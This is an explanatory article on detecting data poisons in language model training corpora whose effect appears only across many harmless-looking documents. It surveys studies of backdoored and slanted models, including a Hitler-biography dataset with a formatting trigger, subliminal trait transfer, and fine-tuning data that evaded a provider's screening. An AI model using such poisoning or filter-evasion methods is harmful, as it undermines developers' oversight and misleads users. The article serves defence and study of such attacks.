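# Detecting data poisons that show only across many documents

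## Why some poisons cannot be seen in any single document

Data poisoning means placing material, called the poison, in an AI model's training data so that the model acquires a property its developer did not intend. Researchers have studied poisoning in many kinds of model, but it is especially hard to guard against in language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they learn from more text than any group of people could read.

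Developers build a language model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to better predict each next word in a very large collection of text, the corpus, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning continues training on a far smaller set of examples, often questions paired with the answers the developer wants. It gives the model a manner or a skill, and some companies sell it as a service to customers who upload their own examples.

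Poison can enter during pretraining or fine-tuning. Anyone can publish a web page and wait for a crawler to collect it. Fine-tuning data are harder to reach because most data used after pretraining come from private sources, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), an analysis of backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI models. *AI Integrity* leaves open whether poisoned web text could produce something as complex as a lasting loyalty to one party, which may need more precise control than an outsider has.

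A poisoner usually wants to give the trained model a disposition, a tendency that shows across many prompts, such as favouring one country. Some poisons add a trigger, a feature the prompt must have for the disposition to appear. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives particular words, whole sentences and writing styles as examples of triggers in text. A model with such a trigger has a backdoor, and it behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

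Developers mostly filter training data one document at a time, using a classifier or a second language model to find and remove whatever looks bad. This method, called pointwise detection, suits poisons that contain visibly harmful text or strange strings of characters. It also scales well to a large corpus, because the verdict on one document does not depend on any other, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of documents. Comparing every pair of documents takes far more work, since a million documents make about 500 billion pairs. Even a decision about a whole dataset often depends on a count of single-document verdicts. For example, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, point out that OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected a customer's dataset when too many of its individual examples broke the usage policies.

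### Two cases in which harmless documents add up

Each document in an aggregate-only poison is harmless, and the poison takes effect only when a model learns from many of them together, so pointwise detection has nothing to find. A 2024 experiment that involved no attacker showed that a model can learn this way.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether deleting a dangerous fact from a training corpus stops a model from learning it when indirect hints remain. They gave five large cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model, on 25,225 short examples, about 5,000 per city. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. No example gave a labelled city's real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres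 from the labelled one, so that no nearby city could reveal its identity.

One example gives a single distance, which isn't enough to identify a city. City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, so it lies somewhere on a ring about 3,100 kilometres from the point in the middle of the Atlantic that is opposite Sydney on the globe. Many towns lie on that ring. The distance to a second known city gives a second ring, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which of the two is correct. The researchers also added noise to the distances, so the model needed more than three.

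When asked in plain words after training which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick the unnamed city's typical food from a list whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, it put 57% probability on the right answer.

Another of their tasks shows how little evidence a single document can hold. Each model was trained on single tosses of a biased coin that came up heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' stated probabilities were inaccurate, but they differed consistently enough for the researchers to sort 22 of 24 trained GPT-3.5 models by the coin used in their training.

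Treutlein and colleagues cautioned that the ability varied considerably between runs and prompts and was weak on complicated patterns. Their training sets were also built for the purpose and contained little irrelevant material. They thought models of that time were unlikely to show the ability in situations where safety was at stake. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two. According to the review of earlier work in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), several groups had by mid-2025 observed frontier models drawing on their training in this indirect way and acting unsafely.

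The second case is much closer to a real poison. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a dataset based on Adolf Hitler's biography, in a paper on what they called weird generalization. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and measures the effect again. In 90 examples, a user asks a personal question and the assistant gives an answer that fits Hitler's life, such as naming Wagner as its favourite composer. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and school mathematics. The 90 personal questions make up just under 3% of the data, and all carry the same unusual formatting instruction, which gives the model a trigger.

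Each answer, such as a liking for Wagner, is inoffensive and true of many people, but the whole set fits only one man. Biographical facts identify him just as distances identify a place in the example of the rings on the globe.

Without the formatting instruction, a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on this set calls itself ChatGPT and behaves normally. With it, the model's reply to "What is your name?" contained "Hitler" 31% of the time in the new measurements. 11% of its answers to a set of general questions unrelated to biography or Germany were misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways the 90 examples never showed. The model had associated the facts with a person and taken on some of what it had learned about him in pretraining.

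It is doubtful how far the model had become Hitler. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of fine-tuned models 175 clear, mostly high-stakes questions, 20 times each, and counted how often the answers contradicted one another. The Hitler model was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". They conclude that it has no stable persona and brings up Hitler and Nazi themes in almost any context. The version with a trigger showed the same confusion when the trigger was present. This weakens any claim that 90 harmless answers can install a working character with goals of its own. It does little to reassure developers, who would not want to release either model. It also suggests that people examining such a model should look for a subject that keeps intruding as well as for a consistent personality.

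### The limit on judging one document at a time

A filter's detection rate is the share of poisons it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean items it flags. Suppose a filter runs over a set like the one above, with 90 poison examples and 3,000 clean ones, and flags 60 of the poisons and 30 of the clean examples. Its detection rate is 67% and its false positive rate is 1%. A third of the flagged items are clean, and a person could separate them from the poisons in an afternoon. If the same 90 poisons were hidden among a million clean examples, the same rates would give 60 correct detections and 10,000 false alarms.

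A filter's detection rate and false positive rate are informative only together, and the useful quantity is the gap between them. A filter that flags half of all documents at random catches 50% of the poisoned ones but also flags 50% of the clean ones, so the gap is zero.

Davies and colleagues argue that a pointwise filter, which judges each document on its own, cannot separate some poisoned data from normal data, however good its classifier. They consider customers who upload data to a fine-tuning service to get around a model's safeguards, but the argument is general. A usable filter must let normal documents through, and these vary because there are many unremarkable ways to answer the same question. Someone can therefore build a dataset entirely from documents that would each pass as normal, but whose harm comes from which ones occur together. Any pointwise rule strict enough to flag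 these documents would also flag them when an innocent user uploaded them.

Let P be the distribution of individual clean documents and Q the distribution of individual poison documents. A pointwise rule, which judges each document separately, flags some set A of documents, so its detection rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). However good the classifier, the gap Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set. If individual poison documents have the same distribution as clean ones, that distance is zero and no pointwise rule does better than chance.

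Davies and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models on data of this sort, and OpenAI's screening let the data through. They also built stricter monitors of their own, including one that looked for suspicious exchanges. It blocked roughly two thirds to three quarters of the exchanges from two older attacks, which relied on ciphers and hidden codes, but almost none from one of the new datasets.

One reasonable objection is that what counts as "normal" depends on what the reader knows. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both kinds of dataset from that study and gave a GPT-5 judge a full description of the scheme, including the code. For each kind, the judge removed all 1,035 coded examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. This was an informed defence, meaning that the defender knew the poison's target and method in advance, which real defenders do not. The clean examples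 were also ordinary multiple-choice questions. The test therefore shows that a judge with the code can recognise coded data, but it doesn't show how many innocent look-alikes the same judge would remove, and the argument depends on that number.

A real poison may also be less well hidden than the theoretical limit allows. Ninety personal questions in one odd format are rarer in ordinary data than 90 random questions, which gives a pointwise filter a weak signal. Comparing the documents offers a better chance of detection. If one personal answer in ten happened to fit Hitler's life, the probability that 90 answers chosen without regard to him would all fit is 1 in 10^90. Together, the right 90 documents are overwhelming evidence, but they are hard to identify, because there are about 10^175 ways to choose 90 examples from 3,090, and because a big enough corpus will contain 90 harmless answers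 that fit some famous person by accident. Corpus-level detection, which judges documents by what they share with other documents or how they differ from them, has to deal with both problems. Davies and colleagues expect detection to be hardest in pretraining data, which contains too much text to examine sizeable subsets of it together.

### Where the signal can sit

The unnamed cities and the Hitler answers both spread their signal across documents as facts. A person who read the documents together could work out the answer and explain it to someone else. A defender who searches a corpus by subject therefore has the best chance of finding this kind of poison.

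The signal can also be a slant in tone, wording or choice of example that runs through many texts on unrelated subjects. Draganov and colleagues studied sets of short answers to everyday requests, written by a model that favoured some target (the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin), with every open reference to the target removed. The answers look as if they were written to train a chatbot to be brief. One turns a sentence about an engineer into the passive, and another defines an API as "a software intermediary". An informed judge picked out only a few of the pro-British answers, including one that consoles a friend with "Oh, love, how dreadful" and one that lists bin liners among the things people forget for a party. A mention of bin liners is not reason enough to delete a document. Yet after fine-tuning on the pro-British set with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named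 the United Kingdom in half of its answers to questions about its favourites. The figure was 80% for the Reagan set and near zero for models trained on comparable clean answers.

A slant can arise without any attacker. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on economics answers that leaned left or right moved its views in the same direction on criminal justice, medicine and moral questions. Even the data meant to be balanced left the models to the right of the original GPT-4.1. An unexpected disposition is therefore not proof of poisoning, since it may come from an honest editor's point of view.

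The last possibility is a statistical trace that carries no meaning for a human reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call the passing of traits through such traces subliminal learning. They trained a "student" model only on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that favoured owls, and the student went from naming the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time to over 60%. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time. In an earlier summary of the work, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report that they could not reliably find the trait in the data, either with language-model classifiers or by reading many examples themselves.

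However, the trace passes only between models that share a starting point or behave very similarly. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in open models that it vanishes when the developer trains all the weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on to them. It also mostly disappears when the standing instructions differ between training and use. The trace can also be detected in a dataset as a whole. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make a whole dataset of numbers most probable, and in 18 of 20 attempts the resulting instruction named the teacher's favourite animal.

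Slants and traces are easy to confuse, because in both cases a model wrote the data and no single example reveals the effect. A fair way to tell them apart is to check whether the effect transfers from one family of models to another. Owl numbers from one family have little effect on a student from another, but the pro-Reagan and pro-Catholic answers, which Google's Gemma model wrote, worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and on Llama and Qwen models from other companies. Draganov and colleagues suggest, but have not shown, that models learn common associations between wording styles and particular subjects during pretraining. If so, the slant is in the language itself, and a corpus search might detect it.

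### What a defender has to work with

A defender's options depend on which of four things they have: the corpus, records of where each document came from (its provenance), the model before the training in question, and the model after it. The work has four steps. The defender can search the corpus for themes that documents share and audit the trained model for dispositions nobody has reported. They can use training-data attribution to estimate how much each training document contributed to a given behaviour. They can also run a retraining test, which trains the model again with and without a suspected group of documents to see whether the disposition appears.

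| Step | Corpus | Provenance records | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the corpus | needed | useful | – | – |
| Audit the model | – | – | useful, for comparison | needed |
| Trace a disposition to documents | needed | useful | – | needed, usually with its weights |
| Test a group by retraining | needed | – | needed, as the starting point | useful, for comparison |

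Provenance matters more for aggregate-only poisons than for ordinary ones. If 90 harmless answers all came from one account in one week, their shared origin is a reason to read them together, even if nothing in their contents is. A careful poisoner would spread the answers across accounts and dates, which would make provenance records less useful. Cloud and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should examine the origins of data and models as well as behaviour, and Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the finished model.

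Few defenders hold all four. The company that trained a model may have everything, at least while it keeps its records. A firm that downloads an open-weight model has only the finished model, so it can audit the model but can't trace a disposition back to the training documents. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a strong position because it holds the customer's data and the model from before and after training. But it has to decide quickly for a great many customers, nearly all of them honest, and a false alarm means turning away someone who did nothing wrong.

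## Searching a corpus for themes that many documents share

A defender who has the corpus can search it before training, or afterwards if the model misbehaves. The defender turns each document into a list of numbers, called its representation, and uses these to group similar documents. They compare each group with a reference corpus, which is text they believe to be clean or at least typical, and give a short name to any theme that is unusually common in the group. A person or a language model then reads the documents that share the theme and judges whether they could be a poison.

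Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, carried out all five steps on real data, although they were looking for accidents rather than attacks. They used Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, and one is labeled as preferred, so a model trained on the pairs learns to write more like the preferred answers. The researchers recorded which concepts appeared in each pair, ignoring which answer was preferred, and clustered pairs with similar concepts. In each cluster they measured how much more often a concept appeared in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and compared this difference with the rest of the dataset. They kept a difference only if it was in the same direction in both halves of the data. GPT-5-mini described each cluster from random examples, and the researchers then browsed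 the examples themselves.

One cluster contained requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas while relaxing in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers described the scene in vivid detail, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After training, the model wrote such scenes enthusiastically. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language account from the company behind the study, points out that nobody would think to write a test for this. Clusters of this kind often made up about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which is close to the scale a search for poisons has to reach. Predictions from the dataset-wide comparison accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the model's use of each concept changed in training. For changes tied to one kind of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because those prompts were so rare.

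### Why a small group shows what a whole corpus hides

Suppose the defender scores every document on a theme, such as warmth toward one country, and scales the scores so that clean documents have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The corpus also contains m poisoned documents, which score d higher on average. A rule of thumb in Goodfire's guide to its data viewer is that a d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even when d is 0.5, about 31% of clean documents score higher than the average poisoned one, so the score is nearly useless for judging a single document.

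Now take a group of n documents that includes all the poisoned ones, and add up the scores. If the scores are independent, the sum for n clean documents averages zero and has a standard deviation of √n, because high and low scores partly cancel. The poison adds m·d to the sum. Measured in standard deviations, the group therefore stands out by

z = m·d / √n

The figures below are an illustration with invented but plausible values: 250 poisoned documents and a d of 0.5, so m·d is 125.

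| Documents in the group | Share that is poison | z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.000025% | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.4 |
| 500 | 50% | 5.6 |
| 250 | 100% | 7.9 |

The same 250 documents that are invisible in the whole corpus are obvious in a group of 500. However, a defender who doesn't know where to look has to test many groups, and some will score high by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm across a million groups at 5%, the defender can allow each group only a 1 in 20 million chance, which corresponds to a z of about 5.3. At that threshold, the formula gives about 550 documents as the largest group in which the 250 can be detected, so at least 45% of the group has to be poison.

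This makes the grouping rule the most important choice in the search. If the rule scatters the 250 documents evenly over ten groups of 500, each group has a z of 0.56 and none stands out. Even with a perfect grouping, the search can't detect a poison below a certain size. A group can't be smaller than the poison inside it, so z can't exceed d·√m, and with a d of 0.5 the search needs at least 112 poisoned documents. A poison of 90 documents, the size of the Hitler set, would need a d of about 0.56.

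The calculation so far is too kind to the defender, because it treats clean groups as random draws from one pool. Real groups differ from each other for innocent reasons. A cluster of travel blogs is warmer about some countries than a cluster of court reports. Let τ be the standard deviation of these innocent differences between group averages. The formula becomes

z = (m·d / n) / √(1/n + τ²)

Suppose τ is only 0.1, a tenth of the spread between individual documents. Then z drops from 5.6 to 2.3 for the group of 500 and from 7.9 to 4.2 for the pure group of 250, so both fall below the bar. Adding more poison doesn't solve this, because z in a pure group cannot exceed d/τ, which is 5 here. To find a faint theme, the defender has to make the clean groups more alike, mostly by choosing a better reference.

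### What to compare each group with

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, finding out which texts a developer used for training, but it faces the same difficulty. It states that a departure from the reference is meaningful only if the reference is a suitable comparison population. It also finds that detecting a departure in a whole collection is easier than identifying the documents responsible for it. In the example above, half of the group of 500 is clean, and the theme score doesn't show which half.

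The simplest baseline is the rest of the corpus. Bhalla and colleagues compared each concept's difference between preferred and rejected answers with the dataset-wide difference, rather than with zero. Preferred answers tend to be longer and so contain more of almost everything, and subtracting the dataset-wide difference removes that effect.

A reference corpus that covers every subject can still be misleading. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) studied documents planted in a searchable library that a chatbot consults, which is a different attack from poisoning training data. The planted documents stood out in a library of Wikipedia articles because security terms such as "bypass" and "injection" were rare there, but the same words were ordinary in a library drawn from a security forum. In small, exploratory trials, detection difficulty differed between the two libraries by a factor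 of 13 to 62.

The reference should therefore resemble the group in everything except the possible poison. For example, recipes can be compared with other recipes, or a forum's posts with posts from the same forum a year earlier. This matching lowers τ and removes obvious false alarms. But if a poisoner has also put documents in the reference, the subtraction removes part of the signal.

### Clustering text embeddings

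A text embedding is a list of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering algorithm then groups documents with similar lists. K-means, a common one, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents' lists, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

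Embeddings work well for finding poisons that spread facts about one nameable subject. The examples about City 50337 all mention the same odd label and have much the same form, so their embeddings should be close together. The Hitler answers would be harder to group, because what they share is a connection to Hitler, whom no document mentions. An answer about a favourite composer lies near other writing about music, and one about a childhood ambition lies near other childhood memories.

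Embeddings are also poor at finding slants, because their clusters mostly follow topic. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems and wanted groups based on how the solutions reasoned. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by whether the problem was about time and distance, money or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions gave much the same groups even when asked for reasoning style. Searching for text by its properties showed the same weakness. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops rather than one that repeated itself. A poisoner who spreads pro-British phrasing over recipes, emails and programming questions leaves a little of it in every topic cluster, and this same scattering ruins the pooled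 score.

The smallest useful group is a document and its nearest neighbours. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines such groups in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. It compares the probability a language model assigns to a person's choice before and after the model reads similar records. In one class of flawed records, the choice looked unremarkable alone and became improbable only beside neighbours that consistently showed the opposite preference. Filters that scored each record in isolation missed over 99% of that class. These records were inconsistently labelled, not poisoned, and the method would miss a poison whose documents agree with their neighbours.

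### Clustering a model's activations

Instead of embeddings, two methods from 2018 use activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce as it processes an input. Researchers developed both for classifiers, which sort inputs into labelled classes, and mainly to find poisons with a trigger.

Activation clustering relies on the fact that a model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. Suppose a poisoner puts stickers on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The trained classifier recognises real speed limit signs by their appearance, but it recognises the poisoned pictures by the stop sign and the sticker together. To look for this difference, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, trained a classifier on the suspect data, ran every training example through it and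 recorded the activations of the last hidden layer. Within each class, they compressed the activations to a few dimensions, because distances become uninformative in very many dimensions. They then split the examples into two clusters with k-means.

K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poison. In the 2018 experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poisoned classes split into a large cluster and a small one. Another check was the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. The researchers suggested treating scores above 0.10 to 0.15 as a warning. Their most compute-intensive check, similar to the later retraining test, was to train a new model without the suspicious cluster and see whether it still gave those examples their stated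 label.

Later work found the checks less dependable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that many clean sets of images had silhouette scores as high as those of sets containing backdoored images. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that data with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel, may not separate from clean data in the activations at all.

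*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies the same stages to models that write code. The method is harder to apply to general text corpora because a language model's training data don't come in labelled classes, and the documents in an aggregate-only poison have no false labels that the model must learn a separate reason for. Activation clustering should therefore work best when a poison has a trigger, such as the formatting instruction in the Hitler set, and worst on a slant spread evenly across honest-looking answers.

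Spectral signatures, the other method, look for outliers instead of clusters. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took the activations R(x) for every example x in a class and subtracted the class average R̄. They then found the direction v along which the results varied most, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

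score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

They removed the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons they thought the class might contain, and retrained the model.

The method works if the poison creates most of the variation. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to a class of bird pictures, the largest singular value, which measures variation along the main direction, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The next largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The effect appeared in the trained network's activations but not in the raw pixels, because training had strengthened the feature that predicted the false label.

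They also proved that the method separates clean from poisoned data if the distance between the two populations' averages is at least σ·√(6/ε), where ε is the poisoned share of the group and σ is an upper limit on each population's spread in any direction. That distance is about 3.7σ when 45% of the group is poison, 11σ when 5% is, and 4,900σ for 250 documents in a billion. The constant 6 is loose, so a smaller distance may sometimes be enough, but this method, like the pooling formula, needs a group with a lot of poison in it. Finding a group is also easier than finding its poisoned members. In the earlier illustration, a shift of half a standard deviation exposed a group that was half poison, while the distance that guarantees separating the members of a group that is 45% poison is more than seven times as large.

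In a mixed collection of web pages, the direction of greatest variation will usually be language, length or subject. A defender would have to group documents by those first, look for outliers inside each group, and choose how many directions to examine and how much data to remove. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios. Because real defenders don't know what share of the data is poisoned, the researchers removed a fixed 10% or 15% of it instead of basing the amount on a guess. A company might accept this for a small fine-tuning set, but in a corpus of a billion documents it would mean deleting at least 100 million to catch a few hundred.

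### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. The items are its features, and many of them match an idea that a person can recognise. Peng, Movva and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on passages about the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish, including one that mentions only the Blues and Greens of Constantinople. In their account, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the training as follows. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature values z, and a decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

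‖x̂ − x‖² + λ·‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature values, weighted by λ, which trains the network to leave nearly all of them at zero. Because only a few features can be active for each piece of text, each feature tends to have a single meaning.

Jiang and colleagues used these features to describe whole documents. They ran each text through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, and kept the highest value each feature reached anywhere in the document. A language model had already named each feature by comparing ten passages where the feature was active with ten where it was not. Every document therefore gets a score on tens of thousands of named properties, and the defender doesn't have to decide in advance which ones matter.

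The simplest way to use the checklist is to compare how often each feature appears in two datasets. For each feature, the defender takes the share of suspect documents that contain it, subtracts the share of reference documents that do, and looks at the largest differences first. Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare answers from the chatbot Grok-4 with those of nine other models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. A slant in fine-tuning answers is the same kind of difference. However, a single feature can be too narrow, and several may share one theme. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) merges features into topics according to the words associated with them, and Bhalla and colleagues merge features that tend to be active on the same examples. *LatentDiff* (2026), which compares collections of millions of images, also estimates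 how much more common each kind of item is in one collection than in the other, which gives the reader specific items to look at.

Counting features one by one misses a poison in which every feature is common and only the combination is odd. For this, Jiang and colleagues measured how often two features, i and j, occur in the same document. If p(i) and p(j) are the shares of documents containing each feature and p(i,j) is the share containing both, their measure is

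NPMI = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / −ln p(i,j)

Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 when two features are unrelated and 1 when each occurs only with the other. Suppose each feature appears in 2% of documents. They would appear together in 0.04% of documents by chance, so if they actually do so in 1%, their NPMI is 0.70. Most high scores reflect obvious links, such as the one between dogs and pets, so the researchers kept only pairs of features whose names had little to do with each other.

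In one test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary documents. The texts had odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, or conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The feature pairs exposed these combinations. A language model that read the whole collection and listed correlations found the combinations only in some runs, depending on the order of the documents. The weakness of the feature method is the number of pairs. With 65,536 features there are about 2.1 billion pairs, which by the earlier reasoning raises the required z from 5.3 to about 6.6. Jiang and colleagues accept that a person has to sort through the top pairs.

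The defender can also cluster documents using only selected features. When the researchers kept only the features whose names concerned step-by-step reasoning, the mathematics solutions fell into groups with different writing styles, such as moving from "First" to "Then" or linking steps with "so" and "since". Of the methods here, this seems the best suited to finding slants, provided the defender can guess whether to select features for tone, reasoning or word choice.

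Sparse autoencoders can miss a theme because no feature represents it. The features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder, and Jiang and colleagues got better results when they searched for texts with a given property in data resembling that training text. About 4,000 of their 65,536 features had no published name, and they suggest that this may be because the supplier had removed many harmful features, which are the ones a defender might want. The number sequences that pass on a liking for owls are an extreme case, since the trace has no meaning for any feature to match.

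The features may also fail to reproduce. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and matched their features one to one with those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In one set-up, only 2% of features had a close match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although both versions reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Earlier work they review found that training twice on the same data from different random starts also gives substantially different features, though the two sets cover a similar space. A theme that appears with one autoencoder and not another may still be real, so the defender should confirm it in the text before acting on it.

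Simpler tools usually work better than sparse autoencoders for finding a theme the defender already suspects. Peng and colleagues review large comparisons in which ordinary classifiers and direct questions to a language model beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept named in advance. They argue that sparse autoencoders are strong at finding concepts that nobody has named, which is what a defender who doesn't know the poison's target needs to do.

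### Letting a language model read a sample

A language model can also do much of the search. It reads some documents, flags anything odd, proposes a theme, and searches the rest of the corpus to see how common the theme is. It can use general knowledge, for example to recognise whose life a set of personal answers fits, and it isn't limited to a fixed list of features.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such a system to predict whether a fine-tuning set would make a model misbehave. An auditor based on GPT-5 had tools for sampling and searching a set of 1,000 examples. It read 100 to 200 of them and wrote a short report on the harmful patterns it found and how common they were. A language model read the report five times and scored how consistently the data pushed towards each type of bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these scores with other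 facts, such as how often that type of behaviour had appeared after earlier training runs.

The researchers measured the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The full system scored 0.80, while leading models that saw 100 raw examples and forecast directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Looking for patterns before judging them therefore helped a lot, although part of the improvement came from the statistical model.

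This test favoured sampling because the sets contained so many bad examples. Some consisted entirely of examples written to show one bad behaviour, and in the mixed sets between 10% and 50% of the examples were bad. A sample of 150 from a set with 3% poison contains four or five poisoned examples on average. If the poison is 250 documents in 100,000, the average is 0.4, and about 69% of samples contain none. A language model is therefore more useful for reading groups of documents than for reading a whole corpus. Clustering or feature comparison can first find unusual groups with a higher share of poison, and the model can then read each one closely.

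Its other weakness is inconsistency. The language model that missed hidden combinations in Jiang and colleagues' test also changed its answers when they shuffled the documents, even with its randomness set to zero. A defender should run the search several times with the documents in different orders, and accept a proposed theme only after measuring how much more common it is in the group than in the reference.

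### Grouping by source, author, date or named entity

The defender can also group documents by facts about them instead of by their contents. The 2018 activation clustering paper names dishonest data curators and crowd workers as possible attackers, and either might leave their work under one name or in one batch. A poisoner can't change a document's origin group by rewording the text. There may also be far fewer origin groups than content clusters. With 10,000 sources instead of a million clusters, the required z falls from 5.3 to about 4.4, and the largest workable group in the earlier illustration grows from 550 documents to about 800.

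In a large source, such as a site with ten million pages, 250 poisoned documents are as hard to see as in any other group of that size. Clean sources also differ widely from each other, so the τ in the formula is large. Comparing a source with its own past helps with both problems. For example, an account that changes from gardening to personal questions stands out against its own history. This comparison needs the date when the author wrote or edited the text, since a crawler's collection date may put old and new material together.

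When a corpus has no records of where its documents came from, their content sometimes reveals the source. In the Pile, a public collection of training text, Jiang and colleagues found feature pairs that included question-and-answer format with software, and biography with lists of categories. The first pair came from Stack Exchange pages and the second from Wikipedia pages. A search for unusual combinations will therefore often find only a harmless website with its own style.

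The defender can collect every document that mentions a named entity (a particular person, place or organisation) and compare how they treat it with how other documents treat similar entities, for example comparing a country with its neighbours. This is a natural way to look for a poison that openly praises its target a little in each of many documents. It finds nothing if the poisoner has removed the name, as in the pro-British answers that never openly refer to Britain. It can also raise false alarms, because coverage of a country changes when the country holds an election or starts a war. Combining groupings, say by author, week and entity, can isolate a small poison, but each combination adds groups to test and so again raises the threshold for flagging any one of them.

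### Naming a group and passing it to a reader

A group of documents needs a description before anyone can judge it, however it was found. Chen and colleagues (2018) summarised text clusters by their typical topics. Language models now write the descriptions, usually by comparing examples inside the group with examples outside it.

A cluster's description can be wrong, but this is easy to check. Jiang and colleagues gave a language model only the descriptions of their clusters, asked it to assign each text to one, and counted how many texts returned to their original cluster. In the clusters based on ordinary embeddings, a description about counting objects recovered 98% of its members, while one about time, distance and speed recovered only 42%. The second description would therefore give a reader a poor idea of what its cluster contained. To check differences between datasets, the researchers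 asked another language model whether each text had the proposed property, then recalculated the difference from its answers.

The reader should then see the description, the size of the group, the comparison with the reference, and both typical and random members, because typical members alone make a group look more uniform than it is. The hardest part of the decision is judging intent, which cannot be read from any representation. In Tulu 3, an open dataset used for fine-tuning, the feature-pair method connected mathematics prompts with the idea of hope. Jiang and colleagues read the examples and found that many answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A model trained on the data also wrote the phrase, sometimes even in reply to programming questions. A poison with a trigger would look like this. They found the explanation in the dataset's documentation, which shows that the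 developers had told the model that wrote the answers to use the phrase.

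## How filters that compare documents have fared against known poisons

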